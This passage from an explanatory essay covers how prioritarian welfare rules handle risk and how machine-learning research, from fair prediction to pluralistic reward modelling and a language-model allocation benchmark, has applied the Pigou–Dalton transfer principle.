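- **Ex ante:** Σ_i g(Σ_s p_s w_is). Work out each person's expected well-being, then apply g and add up. Some learning systems have a similar structure, maximising a function of expected returns.
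- **Expected equally distributed equivalent:** Σ_s p_s g⁻¹((1/n) Σ_i g(w_is)). Work out Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent for each state, then take the expectation.

The table applies the rules to the toss, using square roots, and adds a shared gamble in which Carlie and Dave both get 80 or both get 20. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Prospect | Ex post | Ex ante | Expected equivalent |
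|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 20, or 20 and 80 | 13.42 | 14.14 | 45 |
| Both at 80, or both at 20 | 13.42 | 14.14 | 50 |
| 50 each for certain | 14.14 | 14.14 | 50 |
| 46 each for certain | 13.56 | 13.56 | 46 |

All three rules agree with the prioritarian ranking when nothing is uncertain, but each fails some desirable condition under risk. Separability for prospects, in the last column of the next table, means that a choice does not depend on the well-being of people it cannot affect in any state.

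| Rule | State Dominance | Ex Ante Pareto | Ex Ante Pareto if all share the same fate | Separability for prospects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex post | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ex ante | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expected equivalent | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, illustrates a problem with the ex ante rule. Suppose climate change will either benefit the extreme latitudes and harm the low ones, or do the reverse, and either way the final distribution will be much worse than without climate change. If nobody's expected well-being falls, the change is harmless under the ex ante rule, even though people with the same concern for equality would condemn it once they knew which scenario had occurred.

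The ex post rule has a different problem. It ranks 46 each for certain above the shared gamble, although the gamble cannot create inequality and gives both people a higher expectation. The philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve make a similar objection with a single patient, who is equally likely to develop a severe or a slight impairment and must choose a treatment beforehand. One treatment leads to a level of 4 or 7, and the other to 2 or 10. The riskier treatment gives the higher expectation, 6 against 5.5, but the ex post rule with square roots favours the safer one. Some prioritarians reply that their view applies only to conflicts between people. Others accept the result, arguing that a benefit matters more in a future where the patient is badly off.

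Fleurbaey's own proposal is the expected equally distributed equivalent, which follows from State Dominance and two limited Pareto conditions. One condition applies where there is no risk, and the other where everyone faces the same risk and always ends up equal. By State Dominance, extended to ties, replacing the outcome in each state with its equally distributed equivalent leaves the prospect as good as before. The new prospect has no inequality in any state, so the second Pareto condition applies and ranks it by the expectation everyone shares. Some people object that a catastrophe for everyone at once is especially bad. Fleurbaey suggests that this intuition comes from worrying about later generations, whom the analysis already includes.

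This rule violates Separability for prospects. Suppose one person faces a choice between 48 for certain and an even chance of 80 or 20, and the only other person is an ancient Egyptian, whom the choice cannot affect. With square roots, if the Egyptian's level was 4, the gamble is better, scoring 20.2 against 19.9 for the certain 48. If the Egyptian's level was 100, the certain 48 is better, scoring 71.6 against 71.0. Parfit's remark about Egyptology therefore applies to this rule under risk, even though the prioritarian ranking is separable when outcomes are certain.

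### Deciding as if fully informed

Utilitarians who rely on Harsanyi's theorem, such as Broome, treat the violation of Ex Ante Pareto as a decisive objection. If a choice lowers everyone's expected well-being, it is hard to say for whose sake anyone would make it.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, reply with a case about two children, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, helps them. The first of two medicines would leave both children considerably impaired, with a utility of 0.8 each. The second would give one child perfect sight, with a utility of 1, and leave the other severely impaired, at 0.65. Each child is equally likely to be the one who does well, so the second medicine gives both a higher expected utility, 0.825.

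Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that Teresa would rightly choose 0.8 for both children if she knew which child would otherwise do badly. She does not know, but because she would make the same choice whichever child it was, they conclude that she should make it now. A guardian who favours the gamble on a child's behalf does so without knowing the result, and if both children's guardians knew it, one of them would object.

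This argument will not persuade a utilitarian, who would choose the unequal medicine in both states because its total is higher, 1.65 against 1.6. Many prioritarians would agree, since the unequal medicine also has the higher sum of square roots and of logarithms. The argument is meant for people who already favour the equal outcome under certainty, and it gives them a reason to keep State Dominance and reject Ex Ante Pareto.

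The full-information argument also does not apply when full information would lead to different choices in different states. It therefore does not cover a single patient or people who share the same fate. In those cases, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think it reasonable to follow expected well-being. Their view fits the expected equally distributed equivalent better than the ex post rule.

An equal chance may also be valuable as a matter of fairness. If only one of two people can have a prize, tossing a coin for it seems fairer than handing it to one of them, but the final levels of well-being are the same either way. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve leave open whether this kind of fairness matters. If it does, a full description of the outcome must include the loser's chance of winning, and Teresa might reasonably choose the gamble. The Pigou–Dalton principle would not settle her choice, because the outcomes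 would differ in more than well-being.

The problem also comes up in public health. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties, judging that the expected harms to each woman modestly outweighed the expected benefits. Screening would have considerably helped some of the women who would otherwise end up worst off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that doctors should not advise patients to do something with a negative expected benefit. But they argue that public officials, who are also responsible for distributive justice, should not treat a slight gain in everyone's expected well-being as a sufficient reason for a policy.

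### Ord's counterexample

A prioritarian might defend a breach of Ex Ante Pareto on the ground that it leads to a more equal result. *A New Counterexample to Prioritarianism* (Ord 2015) describes a case where this defence is unavailable. One prospect gives two people either 4 each or 100 each, with equal probability. The other gives them 36 and 49 for certain. The gamble always leads to equality and gives each person an expectation of 52. But if g is the square root function, the ex post rule scores the gamble at 12 and the certain outcome at 13. It therefore ranks the certain outcome higher, even though that outcome is less equal, has a lower expected total and is a worse prospect for both people. Similar cases exist for every strictly concave g, with two slightly unequal certain levels just below the average of a sufficiently risky shared gamble.

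Adler and the philosopher Nils Holtug replied that prioritarians give inequality no weight in itself, so it is unclear why this should trouble them more than any other breach of Ex Ante Pareto. Alexandrie (2023), in *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?*, finds this reply unsatisfying because many people become prioritarians out of a preference for more equal distributions. Alexandrie proposes handling risk with the expected equally distributed equivalent, which scores the gamble at 52 and the certain outcome at 42.25, and proves that this rule avoids all cases of this kind. The ex post rule applies the concave function g to risk as well as to inequality, and taking the inverse of g in each state removes the extra caution about risk.

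This answer requires prioritarians to give up Anteriority, the principle that two prospects are equally good if each person has the same chance of reaching each level in both. Carlie and Dave each have an even chance of 80 or 20 in both the original toss and the shared gamble, yet Fleurbaey's rule scores them at 45 and 50. McCarthy makes Anteriority part of the definition of prioritarianism because it keeps comparisons between people out of the evaluation. Alexandrie responds that Parfit's original lecture did not discuss risk. Fleurbaey points out that only the shared gamble offers a chance that nobody ends up badly off, which might matter even to someone who does not care about comparisons between people. Ord's case is a strong objection to the ex post rule, but not to the Pigou–Dalton principle or to every prioritarian rule.

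### When expected well-being is not the right measure

The conflict between State Dominance and Ex Ante Pareto also depends on Bernoulli. Suppose that a chance of losing 30 units of well-being matters more to Carlie than an equal chance of gaining 30, so that the value of a prospect for her is the expectation of some concave function h of her well-being. If h is the square root, the toss is only as good for her as 45 for certain. The same is true for Dave, so a certain 46 each is better for both of them, and preferring it no longer breaches Ex Ante Pareto.

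If h is the same function as g, the ex post rule satisfies every axiom in the table, and Harsanyi's theorem becomes an argument for prioritarianism, because it produces a sum of h(w), which is a prioritarian rule when h is concave. A utilitarian who adds up w then violates Ex Ante Pareto. But this solution requires prudent caution about one's own life to match exactly the priority that morality gives to the worse-off. If the two functions differ, the conflict returns for both utilitarians and ex post prioritarians.

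Some measures of well-being rule out this solution. Economists often use von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, which they construct from a person's preferences between gambles so that those preferences follow expected utility. This makes Bernoulli true by definition. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve use such a measure for Adam and Bill. Greaves (2015), in *Antiprioritarianism*, argues that prioritarianism defined on this scale is a different theory from prioritarianism about quantities of well-being, and is not supported by the intuition that the worse-off have priority.

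### Buchak's argument from the veil of ignorance

Harsanyi had another argument for utilitarianism, in which someone chooses between distributions without knowing which person they will be. If they have an equal chance of being anyone and maximise expected well-being, they will choose the distribution with the highest average. *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak, 2017) keeps the equal chances but replaces expected utility with a theory that lets people give more weight to worse possibilities.

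The theory starts with the worst possible level and adds each further gain multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that gain. If r(p) = p², a gain with a probability of one half is multiplied by a quarter. Behind the veil, someone who is equally likely to end up at 80 or 20 is sure of 20 and has an even chance of 60 more, so the prospect is worth 20 + 60/4 = 35. This is the same as giving the worse-off person a weight of three quarters and the better-off person a weight of one quarter.

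In a population of n people, the person ranked k-th from the top gets a weight of r(k/n) − r((k−1)/n). If r is convex, meaning that its slope rises with p, lower-ranked people get larger weights. The result is a generalized Gini rule, so it satisfies Pigou–Dalton. Setting r(p) = p² gives the standard Gini weights.

The argument still needs a reason for caution behind the veil. Buchak considers an acquaintance whose sore shoulder may be due to a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle, while ice is safer but less effective for a spasm. Buchak thinks we should choose ice if we do not know the person's attitude to risk and, more generally, that a choice for a stranger should reflect the most cautious reasonable attitude. Behind the veil, this rule gives priority to the relatively worse-off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve object to veil arguments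 in general, denying that sacrificing one person for another is like taking a risk with a single life. A critic can make this objection and still accept Buchak's advice about the shoulder.

Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, considers cases where the distributions themselves are uncertain. If Carlie and Dave share the risk attitude r(p) = p², each values the toss at 35, so both prefer 46 for certain and the original conflict disappears. But it returns in other cases, such as the one in the table, where the two states are equally likely and the last column gives each person's own valuation with the same r.

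| Prospect | Cat and Dan in state 1 | Cat and Dan in state 2 | Value to Cat and to Dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 32 and 32 | 56 and 24 | 38 and 26 |
| D | 32 and 28 | 60 and 32 | 39 and 29 |

C has a Gini score of 32 in both states, while D's is 29 in one state and 39 in the other. Applying the same caution to these scores gives 32 for C and 31.5 for D, so society would choose C even though both people prefer D. Nebel shows that an ex ante version can choose a prospect with a worse distribution in every state. The version that Nebel thinks follows most naturally from the veil treats being Cat or Dan in either state as four equally likely possibilities, and it can make both mistakes. Buchak's later *Relative Priority* defends the same family of rules without the veil, but only for distributions that are certain.

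## How AI research has used the principle, 2018 to 2026

A machine-learning system that makes decisions for many people needs a rule for combining its effects on them into one score. Since 2018, several papers have chosen that rule partly by requiring it to satisfy the Pigou–Dalton principle, and others have used functions that happen to satisfy it. The quantity transferred between people differs from paper to paper and is seldom well-being.

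### From fair predictions to fair policies

In 2018, researchers in algorithmic fairness mostly tried to equalise something, such as error rates, across people or groups. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, objected that judging models by equality alone can favour the wrong one. In their example, one model gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. The first model scores better on an inequality index, although four of the five people do better under the second and the fifth loses only 0.02.

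They proposed measuring fairness by the average of b^α, where b is a person's benefit and α lies between 0 and 1. This function is strictly concave, so it obeys the strict form of the principle, which they list among their axioms. The training procedure then minimises prediction error while keeping average welfare above a floor τ. For a linear model that predicts θ·xᵢ for a person whose true value is yᵢ, the problem is

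minimise Σ (θ·xᵢ − yᵢ)² subject to (1/n) Σ (θ·xᵢ − yᵢ + 1)^α ≥ τ.

On two datasets, one about reoffending and one about crime in American communities, the Atkinson index of benefits fell steadily as the floor rose, but accuracy also fell. On the community data, the model met high floors mainly by adding a constant to everyone's prediction. Adding 0.5 to benefits of 0.5 and 1.5, for example, lowers the Atkinson index (with ε = 0.5) from 0.067 to 0.029 without reducing anyone's benefit. The fall in inequality is therefore weak evidence that the constraint redistributes anything.

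The definition of benefit matters even more. In the formula above, benefit is the predicted value minus the true one, plus 1. Suppose the model predicts salaries, in units of $100,000. Someone who deserves 0.9 gets 0.6, so their benefit is 0.7, and someone who deserves 0.2 gets 0.4, so theirs is 1.2. A Pigou–Dalton transfer of 0.2 in benefit raises the first salary to 0.8 and lowers the second to 0.2. This counts as an improvement because the model had underrated the higher earner, but Dalton would have called it a transfer from poor to rich.

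Weng's *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applied the principle to systems that learn by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Weng gave each user a separate reward and required the function that combines these rewards to treat users alike, to rise when anyone gains, and to rise with every Pigou–Dalton transfer. Maximin fails the last two requirements. Many functions meet all three, and Weng used the generalized Gini rule as an example.

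He tested it on a simulated road junction with eight lanes, treating each lane as a "user". The average wait was 420.72 time steps with a standard controller and 427.05 with the Gini controller, which is 1.5% longer, but the Gini controller spread the waits much more evenly across lanes.

Weng computes each lane's expected return before applying the Gini weights, so the evaluation is ex ante. A controller that picked one lane at random in each run and favoured it throughout would give every lane the same expected wait. It could therefore score as well as a controller that shared the green light evenly in every run, even though the lanes' actual waits would be unequal every time.

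Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, asked which functions a fair learner could use at all. His axioms include a version of Separability, and they also require that doubling everyone's level doubles the score and that the score is 1 if everyone is at 1. Together they leave only the power-mean family,

M_p = [ (1/n) Σ wᵢ^p ]^(1/p),

which gives the average at p = 1, the geometric mean (or Nash welfare) as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls without limit. The principle enters only at the end, where it restricts p to 1 or less. Cousins uses the weak form, so p = 1 remains and the utilitarian rule counts as fair. The strict form would have excluded it.

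His wording differs from the usual one. If two distributions have the same mean, and nobody is further from it in the first than in the second, the first must be at least as good. Read literally, this makes levels of 1, 5, 5, 5 and 7, 3, 3, 3 equally good, since their distances from the mean match. Among power means with p of 1 or less, only the utilitarian rule ranks them equally. The condition presumably needs a clause that prevents anyone from crossing the mean.

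Cousins also reversed the axiom for losses. Most learning algorithms minimise errors, and a fair measure of total harm should not rise when harm becomes more equal, which requires p to be at least 1. Minimising such a measure can select a different classifier from maximising a welfare function of accuracy. Suppose one classifier has error rates of 1% and 9% for two groups, and another has 5.2% for both. Maximising the geometric mean of the accuracies selects the unequal classifier (94.92% against 94.8%), while minimising the power mean of the errors with p = 2 selects the equal one (5.2% against 6.4%). An 8-point gap is small relative to accuracies above 90% but large relative to errors of a few per cent, so the strength of the preference for equality depends on where the scale starts.

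### One reward for each group

To align a language model with human feedback, developers usually ask people which of two responses they prefer and train a reward model to predict these choices by scoring each response. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

The standard method pools everyone's answers into one reward model. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a model can fail to identify a compromise. In one example, half of a population gives three options, A, B and C, rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 1/2 and 1. Every pair of options ties in the pooled comparisons, so a single reward model cannot identify B as the compromise. Moving from A to B is a Pigou–Dalton transfer of 1/2 from the first half to the second. The utilitarian rule ranks all three options equally, while Nash welfare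 and maximin both rank B highest.

Their method fits a separate reward for each "party" (a person or a group) and calculates the average reward each party would get from a candidate policy. It then combines these averages using the utilitarian rule, Nash welfare or maximin. Because the data are limited, the algorithm scores each policy under the least favourable rewards that are still plausible. In a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, this method with Nash welfare approached the best achievable policy as data accumulated, but the pooled models still fell substantially short of it. As in Weng's work, the evaluation is ex ante, so if the rewards are the same for every prompt, answering half the prompts with A and half with C scores as well as always choosing B.

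Zhong and colleagues also prove that their policy satisfies an "approximate Pigou–Dalton principle". A policy satisfies this principle to within τ if no alternative that narrows the gap between two parties, while leaving their total and everyone else's value unchanged, would raise the welfare score by more than τ. This is a much weaker claim than it sounds, because any policy whose score is within τ of the maximum satisfies it, whatever the welfare function. Even a policy that maximised the sum of squared rewards, which rises as rewards become more unequal, would satisfy it. The preference for equality therefore comes from the choice of Nash welfare rather than from the property the theorem proves.

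Standard training also has an aggregation rule, though nobody chose it. In August 2026, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues proved in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that a pooled model affects each person's expected welfare exactly as if it answered every query by picking a random annotator and copying their choice. The proof assumes that rewards are linear in a fixed set of features and that the training queries resemble those in use. In a choice between A and C, this rule amounts to a coin toss. Both halves of the population have the same expected welfare, but each answer gives one half everything and the other nothing, as in the toss between Carlie and Dave.

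Using random annotators can also produce low total welfare. If a few people care intensely about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way, the majority usually wins, and almost all of the achievable welfare may be lost. Wojtowicz and colleagues prefer to maximise a weighted sum of welfare, which they justify by Harsanyi's theorem, and to add a floor below which nobody may fall. In data from 2,387 annotators of language-model responses, both pooled training and the unconstrained sum left some people worse off than a random choice of response would have. A floor prevents this but lowers average welfare. The resulting rule resembles the sufficientist one, since a transfer between two people above the floor makes no difference to it.

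These methods all need data on many people's preferences, and human answers are expensive. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) considers a developer who lets an AI model guess most people's preferences and can afford to ask humans about only some comparisons. A person's "utility" is the accuracy of the training labels that represent them. The algorithm repeatedly buys the human label that most increases a weighted sum of a concave function of these utilities. In the paper's main setting, improving the labels of someone whose accuracy is 0.6 counts about 2.7 times as much as the same improvement for someone at 0.8. Training on only AI labels predicted preferences less well than training on only true labels, and using human labels for 20% of comparisons closed 75–86% of that gap, although the people in this test were synthetic personas.

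With equal weights, this function satisfies the strict form of the principle. But Ding and colleagues also let the developer double the weight of a target group, which breaks Anonymity and therefore the principle. A small transfer from a target member at 0.8 to someone outside the group at 0.75 then lowers the score.

| Work | What a person's or group's level measures | Role of the principle |
|---|---|---|
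| Heidari and colleagues | Predicted outcome compared with the true one | Strict form, as an axiom |
| Weng | Expected return | Strict form, as an axiom |
| Cousins | Average utility or loss of a group | Weak form, reversed for losses |
| Zhong and colleagues | Average learned reward | Approximate version, proved of the trained policy |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues | Learned reward compared with random choice | None in the argument; a weighted sum fails the strict form |
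| Ding and colleagues | Accuracy of training labels | None in the argument; the function satisfies the strict form if weights are equal |

### Comparing learned rewards

The transfer principle is harder to apply to learned rewards than to incomes, because people's choices between responses do not show which of two people has the higher reward. In the usual statistical model, named after Bradley, Terry and Luce, a person prefers response Y to response X with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the reward of Y minus the reward of X. Adding 5 to all of one person's rewards does not change d, so it changes none of the predicted choices.

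Suppose that Mia's and Tom's comparisons yield the rewards in the first two rows below. The last two rows add 5 to Tom's.

| Tom's scale | Response | Mia | Tom | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | X | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| As fitted | Y | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Plus 5 | X | 4 | 6 | 10 | 24 | 4 |
| Plus 5 | Y | 3 | 7 | 10 | 21 | 3 |

On either scale, Tom prefers Y with a probability of 73% and Mia prefers X with the same probability, so collecting more comparisons could not distinguish the scales. On the fitted scale, going from X to Y is a Pigou–Dalton transfer from Mia to Tom. On the shifted scale, Tom is already better off than Mia, so the Pigou–Dalton transfer is the move from Y to X. Nash welfare and maximin therefore both rank Y higher on the fitted scale and X higher on the shifted scale.

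Any rule that obeys the strict form must reverse its ranking in the same way, because it has to rank Y higher on one scale and X higher on the other. The utilitarian rule avoids this problem because adding a constant to someone's rewards adds the same amount to the total for every option. This works only because the rule ignores who is worse off, which the principle requires a rule to consider.

The scale of each person's rewards is also uncertain. Someone who chooses their preferred response 73% of the time gets a reward gap of 1, and someone who chooses it 95% of the time gets a gap of about 2.9. The second person may care more, or may just be more consistent. Wojtowicz and colleagues report that participants in their data on kidney allocation and food donation differed mostly in the magnitude of their preferences. If some of that difference reflects how carefully people answered, the utilitarian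 sum gives careful people extra influence. Nash welfare avoids this problem, because doubling one person's rewards doubles the product for every option and leaves the ranking unchanged, but it is still sensitive to the zero point.

Zhong and colleagues deal with the zero point by adding the same constant, C₀, which is large enough to keep all the values positive, to every party's reward. They acknowledge that different constants may lead to different policies. Suppose one policy gives two parties −1 and 2 before the constant is added, and another gives them 0.2 each. With C₀ = 3, Nash welfare chooses the equal policy, since 3.2 × 3.2 is more than 2 × 5. With C₀ = 10, it chooses the unequal one, since 9 × 12 is more than 10.2 × 10.2. A large constant makes Nash welfare behave almost like the utilitarian rule.

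Using the same constant for everyone does not put the parties on a common scale either. Each party's reward is a weighted sum of the response's numerical features, and the weights differ between parties. Adding a fixed amount to a feature therefore raises some parties' rewards more than others', without changing anyone's predicted choices.

Wojtowicz and colleagues set each person's zero at the welfare they would get if the system chose between responses at random. This is a better solution, because the comparisons determine the zero and Tom's extra 5 cancels out. Zhong and colleagues mention a similar option from bargaining theory, which is to subtract a baseline for each party before multiplying. But giving everyone a score of zero under random choice does not make them equally well off. A transfer on this scale favours whoever has gained less from the system, who may be the person with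 the better life.

The units in Weng's and Ding's work are easier to compare, since a minute's wait or a wrong label is the same for everyone, but neither unit measures how well a person's life is going. Normalising a reward makes the arithmetic possible but doesn't show who is worse off. Evidence of that has to come from a source other than the pairwise choices. Without it, a preference for equal rewards has little connection with Adler's argument about people's claims.

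### Language models as allocators

Other researchers have studied how language models share things out when nobody has given them a welfare function. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (October 2025), Shi, Ma and colleagues tested 20 models as allocators. Each allocator assigned a series of questions, one at a time, to 12 recipients, all smaller language models of varying ability. The benchmark has 63 series of 50 questions each, drawn from mathematics problems and factual puzzles. If a recipient failed, the allocator could reassign the question, so a run lasted about 100 rounds.

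Efficiency was the number of correct answers divided by their cost, which depended on their length. Fairness was one minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each recipient got, and the overall score was fairness multiplied by efficiency. The researchers grouped questions that the same recipients tended to answer well, so that sharing the work evenly would reduce efficiency.

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
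|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Kimi-K2 (fairest model) | 0.637 | 47.61 | 28.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.490 | 68.93 | 27.98 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest score) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Always the recipient with fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Always one of the most efficient recipients | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

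Random choice outscored 15 of the 20 models, and the rule of helping whoever had the fewest tasks outscored all of them. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian orientation, but the efficiency figures only partly support this. Every model was less fair than random choice and somewhat more efficient, but none reached 60% of the efficiency of the rule that picked efficient recipients, and a committed utilitarian would have been far more efficient than they were. Part of the explanation may be that the allocators started with a public rating of each recipient, and models that rank high for general conversation tended to rely more on these ratings than on actual results. Misjudging which recipients were productive would produce the same inequality as being indifferent to inequality.

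The benchmark is also a weak test of attitudes to the Pigou–Dalton principle. Its score resembles mean income multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient, a welfare function that satisfies the principle. Both factors in that function describe the same distribution, whereas the benchmark's Gini coefficient measures how evenly the allocator spreads tasks and its efficiency term measures what the whole group produces. Moving a task from a busy, capable recipient to an idle, weak one lowers the Gini coefficient but can still lower the score by reducing efficiency. The benchmark also counts every task as a benefit to its recipient, even if the recipient fails at it. This might be reasonable for people who need work, but the recipients were programs, and the test did not measure their well-being.

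The allocations were easy to change. When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its efficiency rose. They also tried four kinds of persuasion on the five highest-scoring and five lowest-scoring models. Promising a reward for equal distributions or threatening a penalty for unequal ones raised fairness by 0.08 on average, and lowered efficiency by 7.28 and 6.26 points respectively. Appeals to evidence and shared norms raised fairness by 0.03, and presenting fairness as a value in itself raised it by 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4 responded most to the threat, gaining 0.23 in fairness and losing 17.92 points in efficiency. Such large changes after a few lines of instruction suggest that the original allocations did not reflect a settled view about distribution. Even with persuasion, no model spread the tasks as evenly as random choice.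 Kimi-K2 came closest, with a fairness score of about 0.78 when promised a reward. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to the systems in use at the end of 2026.
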